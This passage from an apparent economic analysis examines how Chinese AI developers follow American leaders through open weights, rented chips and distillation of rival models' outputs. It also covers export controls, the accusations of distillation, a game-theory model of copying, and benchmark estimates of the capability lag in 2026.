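Rethink Priorities correctly forecast in 2022 that the leading developers would publish less. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) had to estimate the size of leading American models partly from a remark by the head of another company. DeepSeek and some other Chinese developers still publish many of their methods, which the leading American developers are free to use.

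### Reproducing a result without instructions

A follower can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one developer succeeds, others know the goal is achievable and put more effort into it.

| Original | Made public | Rival's version | Months later |
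|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind), better than the original | 7 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta), slightly worse | 23 |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), which predicts the shapes of proteins | Late 2020 | RoseTTAFold (a university team), less accurate | 7 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Models from four companies, near or above GPT-4's level | 11 to 12 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), which reasons at length before answering | September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek), with lower scores | 4 |

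Four rivals to GPT-4 appeared within four weeks of each other, as Willison (2024) noted in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*. OpenAI's secrecy may have helped it stay ahead for a year, but more than one company was still able to follow.

Release dates can understate how far behind the rivals were. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. Unless the rivals also held their models back for seven months, the real lag was longer than a year. A rival's first attempt may also fall short of the original model, and DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview's scores.

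Followers still have work to do after they learn a method. Epoch AI points out that a developer that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power for experiments than for training the models they release. They would need far fewer experiments if they could copy what the leaders had learned.

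### Employees and contractors

Some of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In June 2024, Anthropic released a model that it said beat OpenAI's latest (Goldman, 2024, *Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI heats up*).

Employees can take tacit knowledge to a rival, but they tend to go where the pay and the chips are best. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for local prices, the American companies pay about twice as much. Job moves therefore keep the richest developers close in capability, but can also take talent from poorer ones.

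Contractors that prepare training data for several developers are another possible source of leaks, and their customers are aware of the risk. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, one of the largest of these contractors, in June 2025, and OpenAI then wound down its work with Scale.

### Released weights

A developer can also give away the finished model by letting anyone download and run its learned parameters, or weights. Such a model is called open-weight. Meta announced a model called Llama in February 2023 and shared its weights only with approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. By late March, volunteers and university teams had turned Llama into several chatbots, one of them for about $300.

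Meta released later versions openly, including one with 405 billion parameters in July 2024. DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, and R1 a month later. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run and adapt the model, but does not get the training data or the experience of building it. A follower that relies on other developers' releases will have no newer models to build on if those releases stop. Meta has backed away from open releases, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Baidu, by contrast, started releasing weights after DeepSeek released R1.

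### The "no moat" memo

In early April 2023, a month after the Llama leak, a Google engineer argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. In May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Daniel (2023) named the engineer as Luke Sernau in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*.

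Sernau based his argument on LoRA, a technique that adapts a model by training a small set of extra numbers and leaving the original ones unchanged. Anyone could do this in a day for about $100, and people could add their improvements to each other's. He expected people making thousands of these cheap improvements to overtake a few companies that kept retraining giant models from scratch.

| Sernau's prediction | How it stood in late 2026 |
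|---|---|
| Companies cannot keep their methods secret for long | Mostly right, since rivals reproduced reasoning models within months |
| Free models will be comparable in quality | Partly right, since they are good enough for much routine work but still months behind the best |
| People will not pay for a restricted model if a free one is comparable | Wrong so far, since Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's sales at over $65 billion a year |
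| Small models that people can improve quickly will beat giant ones | Wrong at the frontier, since Kimi K3 has over 40 times as many parameters as the largest leaked Llama |
| Open models will eventually overtake OpenAI unless it opens up | Not yet |
| Meta is the clear winner, because outsiders improve its model for free | Wrong, since the best open-weight models are now Chinese |

His main mistake was about cost. The $100 paid for adapting a model that Meta had already trained at far greater expense, and volunteers could not train the next one. They would struggle even to run the best open models of 2026. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes, about the combined memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips.

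The prediction about payment is harder to judge. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But OpenRouter is a poor sample, because most people who use Anthropic's Claude get it elsewhere. ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that China's AI models earn about $10.7 billion a year in total, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report combined. So a follower that charges low prices can win many users and still lack the money to train its next model.

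### Chips and money

Spending plans for 2026 show how unequal the competition is. The American figures below come from International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* and include some non-AI spending. The Chinese figure is Rhodium's estimate for AI infrastructure.

| Company | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
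| Microsoft | $170–190 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| 13 listed Chinese companies together | $139 billion |

Meta alone is spending about as much as all 13 Chinese companies combined. Rhodium expects the Chinese companies' total spending to double this year, but their AI labs' income covers less than 8 percent of it. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder said his company could not afford to train the largest models.

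Ownership of existing chips is just as concentrated. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s. Comparable totals for the Chinese developers are not available, but Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

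Copying methods cannot make up for a shortage of chips if the leader uses the same methods. Suppose the leader's effective computing power, counting better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold each year. A follower that knows every method but has a tenth of the chips is then one year behind. With hundredfold growth, the same follower would be six months behind but still have a tenth of the leader's effective computing power.

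Followers can close part of this gap by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, but not a tenfold one.

### Suppliers that sell to rivals

Few developers make their own chips. Nvidia sells to most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and many of its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI lists Google as one of Anthropic's main suppliers, although the two compete directly.

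These suppliers help followers the way Rosenberg's toolmakers did. Nvidia spreads the cost of designing a better chip over all its customers, and a new developer can buy the same chip as the leader. Meta's cheap copy of GPT-3 ran on a chip up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used two years earlier.

This works less well when chips are scarce. Renting an Nvidia B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Even if every developer pays the same price, a follower with a fifth of the leader's money can rent only a fifth as many chips.

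Governments can also stop a supplier from selling to some customers. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese customers, but the United States banned exports of those too a year later. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed*, a shortage of Nvidia chips held up a DeepSeek model in 2025.

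### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers got around US chip controls by renting chips in other countries, mainly in South-east Asia. These chips provided an estimated 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*.

An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before renting computing power equivalent to about 750 H100 chips or more to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already renting this much to them must have a licence by February 17, 2027 to continue.

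A week later Reuters reported that Zhipu was late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that the rule could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. The report, which relies on anonymous sources, appeared in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

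Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* says that reduced access to chips had already delayed GLM-5.5, but Reuters' source blamed the delay so far partly on American developers' measures against distillation. The rule was a week old and its deadline was months away, so it can hardly explain much of the delay. Some customers may have reacted early, though, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

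If Moonshot's forecast is right, its lag will grow even if each new model is as close to the leader on release day as before. Its newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, but six months old if it releases one every twelve, which gives the leaders three more months to improve.

The rule may also help the leaders directly. Data centres in Asia that had expected Chinese customers began offering their chips to American ones, and by late November the B300's rental price had fallen 7 percent.

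### Doing more with fewer chips

A shortage of computing power gives followers a reason to look for methods that need less of it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI had used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Zhipu says its GLM-5.4, released in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

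Epoch AI suggests that a developer short of chips may also be more willing to try untested ideas, because a failed experiment costs more when the model is very large. But it notes that the transformer and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips. The leaders can also adopt any efficient method that a follower publishes and run it on ten times as much hardware.

The controls have done more to create demand for Chinese chips. Baidu ordered chips from Huawei in 2023 because it expected to lose access to Nvidia's, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia to delay launch of AI chip in China, say sources* (2023). Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget of at least $4.2 billion to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*.

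Replacing Nvidia will be difficult. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) describes DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China could compensate by making many more chips, but its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, has struggled to expand. The November rules also bar Chinese chip designers from using TSMC or Samsung, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

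Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, he told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He also thinks switching to Chinese chips could eventually make China's developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. The first serious test will be whether they can train a competitive model entirely on domestic hardware.

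## Training a model on a rival's outputs, 2023 to 2026

To distil a rival's model, a follower sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Researchers call the rival's model the teacher and the follower's the student.

The follower picks tasks that its own model, the student, does badly, such as repairing faulty programs. It collects the teacher's answers, throws out the poor ones, and trains the student to predict the rest. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the teacher answers 102 when asked for 17 × 6, but the student gives 102 a probability of only 20 percent. Training adjusts the student's weights slightly to make 102 more likely. After many thousands of adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even on similar questions not in the data.

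In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a more informative version, in which the student learns all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a photograph a 90 percent chance of showing a dog and a 9 percent chance of showing a wolf, the student also learns that dogs look like wolves. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that rivals can't do this with models they reach over the internet, because the owners don't reveal the necessary information. Rivals can train only on the text those models produce. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described today's distillation as one way of making synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model.

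Distillation trains the follower's own model, the student, on the teacher's answers, and the student learns only what it can pick up from them. Copying the teacher's weights would instead give the follower the same model, with all its abilities. The student also has to be fairly capable before distillation, so the follower usually starts with a model that has already learned from ordinary text.

Copying a leader's answers can cost far less than the original research because the follower pays for the solutions but not for the failures that preceded them. The leader had to find out which methods work, and its model may have needed thousands of attempts to learn to solve one kind of problem.

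In a 2025 paper on a model called s1, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed how cheaply a model can be trained on a rival's outputs. They collected worked answers to 1,000 hard questions, mostly in mathematics, from one of Google's Gemini models. They trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on these answers for 26 minutes with 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $20 to rent for that time. Before training, the Alibaba model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 15, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. The Gemini model solved 18.

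The $20 leaves out the cost of training the original model, as does Sernau's $100 for adapting a model. It also leaves out the work of choosing the 1,000 questions. The experiment is good evidence only that a follower can cheaply add a skill to an already strong model.

### What answers don't teach

A model trained on a rival's outputs may pick up the rival's style without its knowledge. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained several small models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the trained models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the training hardly improved the models' results on tests of skills that ChatGPT's answers in the training data barely covered.

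Long tasks are harder to copy than short ones. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains why, using an older result from robotics. The student learns from situations that the teacher got into. When it makes a mistake of its own, it ends up somewhere the teacher never went, and has no example of how to get back. If the chance of a mistake at each step is e, the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is

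1 − (1 − e)^T

The table compares a student that can't recover from its mistakes with a model that makes as many mistakes but corrects nine out of ten.

| Steps in the task | Chance of an uncorrected mistake, no recovery (e = 1%) | Chance if the model corrects nine in ten (e = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

The two models perform similarly on a ten-step task, so a test of short questions would barely distinguish them. This is one reason a student model's benchmark scores can rise more than its ability to do long tasks.

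Models learn to recover from mistakes through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The student model has to make these attempts itself, and Interconnects notes that generating them uses most of the computing power. A rival's model can help by grading the attempts, but the company training the student still needs a lot of chips.

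### The accusations and the replies

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms of service. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges with Claude for each company. Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington think tank.

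| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main skills allegedly copied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis and operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |

These counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. It said the developers had disguised their identities and that it was getting better at detecting and blocking them. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, an imitator can now start copying a new model within a day of its launch.

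None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The White House made similar accusations in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3.

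In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported a sarcastic answer from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who wrote that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good reply to the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out some copying, because Willison (2026) was already discussing Fable 5 on June 10 and a developer can add a rival model's answers late in training.

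Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 also called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests its training data contained text written by Claude, but Moonshot could have collected some of that text from public websites.

The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, made the most detailed official accusation in a joint statement on September 8. They said six companies, the four in the table plus StepFun and Zhipu, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, according to Lyngaas in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

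China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused the United States of double standards (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

The ministry was right that copying goes both ways. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites the American developer Thinking Machines, which used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model. But Moonshot had released that model openly, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's answers and does not sell access in China. The ministry's reply therefore doesn't address whether the Chinese companies had permission. Breaking a supplier's terms is not necessarily theft, though, and several experts quoted by Shen pointed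 out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers.

### How much distillation contributed

In a post on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's alleged exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, since his own team had used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training its Olmo 3 model. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. He doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese developers' abilities, partly because training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and finding out which answers help takes research.

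Others doubted that training on a rival's outputs mattered much for Kimi K3. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of K3's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. K3's results on long tasks support her view. According to Taboga, it came second to Fable 5 on a test of realistic business projects, the kind of work where a model that had only imitated answers should be weakest.

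On the public evidence, "critical core" looks like an exaggeration, though the American agencies may have evidence they did not publish. Lambert's token estimate makes it hard to believe that distillation contributed nothing. SCSP notes that test scores can't separate a developer's own progress from what it copied, so the narrower gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show how much distillation helped. Epoch AI's guess that distillation can make up for only part of a large shortage of computing power seems about right.

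### How investors reacted to two Chinese models

If followers can match a leader's model cheaply, investors should expect the leader to earn less. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models came close to the best American ones.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
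| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |
| Model's price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
| Price of a leading American model | $60 (o1-preview) | $50 (Claude Fable 5) |

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much to use as OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Taboga argues that investors sold Nvidia shares because they took this as a sign that AI would need fewer chips. They were wrong about demand, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the following year.

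K3 was much less of a bargain. Its price per token was well below Fable 5's, but it used about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Running the set cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. It cost $640 with Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker American model. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared.

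In Taboga's view, investors learned from K3 that there was one more supplier at the existing price. That hurt companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell similar models and have little else to offer. Alibaba also develops AI models, but it can rely on its shops, cloud computing and millions of customers. Taboga concludes that good open-weight models move profits from companies that sell only models to companies with complementary assets. Within days, Moonshot itself had to stop taking new subscribers because it was short of one such asset, the computers to serve them.

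The share prices fit this account but can't prove it, as Taboga acknowledges. Both periods fell during earnings season, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war with Iran had flared up again. A simpler explanation for Zhipu's fall is that K3 had just replaced its GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model. Share prices also reflect expected profits, so they don't measure the capability gap or show whether distillation contributed to either model.

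### A game between a leader and a copier

In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) analysed distillation as a game between two companies. The leader already sells a model of fixed quality at a fixed price. The copier decides how many of the leader's tokens to buy for training, at the normal price, and how much to charge for its own model. Customers differ in how much they care about quality, and each buys the model that offers them the most value above its price, or buys nothing.

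If the copier buys n tokens, its model's quality is

quality = highest possible quality − k / n^t

The copy's highest possible quality is below the leader's, k measures how inefficient the training is, and t is between 0 and 1. In several examples t is 0.1, so doubling the number of tokens removes only 7 percent of the remaining gap between the copy's quality and its highest possible quality. As the leader's price rises from a low level, the copier buys more tokens because a good copy earns more. Above some price, the copier buys fewer because even a poor copy can win customers by being cheap.

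Suppose there are a million customers, and the value they put on the leader's model is spread evenly from nothing to $100. The leader charges $60, sells to 400,000 people and earns $24 million. A copier then pays the leader $1 million for answers and builds a model worth half as much to each customer. It earns the most by charging $15. A customer who values the original at $80 would gain $20 after paying for it, but $25 after paying for the copy, and so switches. Only customers who value the original at more than $90 stay with the leader, and those who value it at between $30 and $90 buy the copy.

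| | Leader's profit | Copier's profit | Customers' value above price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | $24 million | 0 | $8 million |
| Copy on sale | $7 million | $8 million | $12.5 million |
| Leader launches its own cheap model | $15 million | −$1 million | $12.5 million |

A regulator could punish copying. In the game, the chance of getting caught rises with the number of tokens copied, and a copier that gets caught loses its business and pays a fine. If c is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine in millions of dollars, the copier in the example expects to earn

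(1 − c) × 9 − 1 − c × F

A fine above $17.7 million makes this copy unprofitable if the copier has a 30 percent chance of getting caught, and $4.3 million is enough if the chance is 60 percent. The copier might respond by buying fewer tokens, which lowers its risk of getting caught but leaves it with a worse model to sell. Sen and colleagues prove that a large enough fine stops copying altogether, provided that even the smallest copier runs some risk of getting caught. The leader then gets its $24 million back, and customers lose the cheaper option.

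Fining a foreign company is harder. The nearest real equivalent came in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, as Lyngaas reported.

If the leader can't detect copying, it can distil its own model by training a smaller one on data it already has, then sell that for slightly less than the copy. In the example, a small model that is as good as the copy and costs $1 million to launch wins all 600,000 of the copier's customers. The threat of this response may be enough to limit the copier. A copier that expects it has to keep its sales below about $1 million, because otherwise the leader would profit from driving it out. The cheaper it is for the leader to respond, the less the copier can earn. If responding costs nothing, the copier stays out, the leader never launches the small model, and customers are back to $8 million.

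The fixed price makes copying look more harmful than it would be. In the example, the leader could cut the price of its original model to $30 instead of launching a small one. If the copier stayed at $15, the leader would win all the copier's customers and earn $21 million from sales. If both kept adjusting their prices, the leader would settle at about $29 and the copier at about $7, with sales of about $16 million for the leader and $2 million for the copier.

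The game also assumes that a copy is always worse than the original and that the leader never improves its model. Interconnects points out that student models sometimes overtake their teachers. Its example is a Claude Sonnet model that was once ahead of the larger Opus, probably because Anthropic had distilled it well. The game therefore helps explain who profits from copying a single model, but it can't show whether the leader's advantage grows over a series of models.

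### What stronger defences would change

In the catch-up equation, effective defences would lower d, the rate at which diffusion closes the gap. Nobody has measured how much of d comes from distillation, so the shares applied to the base example below are only illustrative.

| Share of diffusion that comes from distillation | Leader's capability relative to follower's, if defences stop all of it | Calendar lag |
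|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 times | 6 months |
| A quarter | 1.95 times | 8 months |
| Half | 2.7 times | 12 months |

Even in the last case the lead stays limited, because the follower would still have its own research and the other routes of diffusion. Defences would also not affect models already trained on outputs from Claude or GPT, and any developer can still train on the outputs of those with open weights.

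Defences probably work best for skills that only one developer's model has. In early 2026, Interconnects described Claude as unusually good at carrying out long tasks by itself but predicted that other models would catch up within months. Once several models have a skill, a follower can learn it from any one of them that it can access. A leader could protect a new skill completely by keeping the model for itself, but it would lose income, as Christiano pointed out.

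Reuters' source partly blamed such defences for the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which is an early sign that the defences are having some effect. If they keep working, Chinese developers will have to do more of their own reinforcement learning, which requires chips they are short of.

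## The measured gap between leading and following AI models, 2023 to 2026

If chip controls and defences against distillation are holding Chinese developers back, their models should be falling further behind American ones. To check this, researchers find the earliest leading model that matched or beat a follower's test score and count the months between the two releases.

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. The best closed models are American and most of the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so these estimates also roughly compare the two countries.

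### Counting back from a score

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026 and scored 152.0. These models had set records on the index since October 2025:

| Record-holder | Released | Score |
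|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 7, 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 23, 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 9, 2026 | 162.5 |

GLM-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5 Pro but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. The leaders had therefore passed its level with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, 210 days (about seven months) before GLM-5.2. The capability gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 was 10.5 points.

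The lag grows by a day every day until a better follower appears. By July 15 GLM-5.2 was still the best open-weight model and the lag had reached almost eight months. The next day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level in March, so the lag dropped overnight to 4.4 months. (Moonshot planned to release K3's weights only at the end of July, so people who wanted to run it themselves had to wait.)

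Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period. For January to late May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points, averaged over almost three years.

The four-month average lag is a lenient estimate. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as matching an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The six-month figure fits the 8-point capability gap better, because the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, making 8 points roughly seven months of progress.

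The two estimates are weak evidence that the gap grew between 2025 and 2026. They cover periods of very different lengths, and Epoch AI revises old scores as it adds new results. For example, OpenAI's o3 was 5.8 points behind GPT-5 in the October 2025 scores but 2.9 points behind in the September 2026 scores.

Even a constant lag in time would have meant a growing gap in capability, because the record rose faster after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Before then, it rose by about 6 points a year. A follower that was always six months behind would have trailed the leader by 3 points before September 2024 and by 7 points afterward.

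### Estimates from other tests

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measured the lag in the same way, using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured it by running nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, including two that developers could not have trained on.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also covers only cyber skills, using a version of Epoch AI's index.

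Another analysis used 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. For each score level, it counted the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so.

| Source | Published | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Many benchmarks, average from January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks, average from January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
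| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | 2026 | Nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

Less detailed reports give similar figures. An earlier AISI report put the general lag at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on 291 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware.

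### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from which Chinese model is compared with the leaders. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model so far in the areas it tested, but Epoch AI's scores put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, slightly ahead. On those scores, V4 Pro was 8.5 months behind the leaders when it came out in April 2026, close to CAISI's figure, while K2.6 was five months behind.

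But the choice of tests matters at least as much, because the same model can have very different lags on different tests:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch AI's index, stricter rule | AISI's short tasks | AISI's long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | 8.5 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |

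Each of AISI's short tasks tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its best-known long test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Both Chinese models did worse on the long attacks, as one would expect if distillation copies short answers better than long tasks. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from its short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

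A time lag also doesn't account for differences in price. AISI estimates that a long attack run cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some users would accept an older level of ability to save that much.

The difference between public and private tests is probably the most important. Developers can train their models on public questions or forget to remove them from the training data. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its public figures may understate the gap.

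Private tests can exaggerate the gap between leading and following models. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a model scores lower if the host configures it badly. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have helped its models reach some scores early. Even so, private tests are a better guide than public ones to how a model handles work it has not seen before. A lag of six to nine months on such work seems the most reasonable estimate for 2026.

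The sources also differ on the trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two releases were less than a month apart, so a small change in the starting point can reverse the apparent trend.

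AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that there would soon be no gap. Barry's later estimate of six to seven months does not support that forecast. None of the measurements is recent enough to show the effect of the November chip rule. Tom's Hardware forecast that the rule and the defences against distillation could stretch the lag to nine months.

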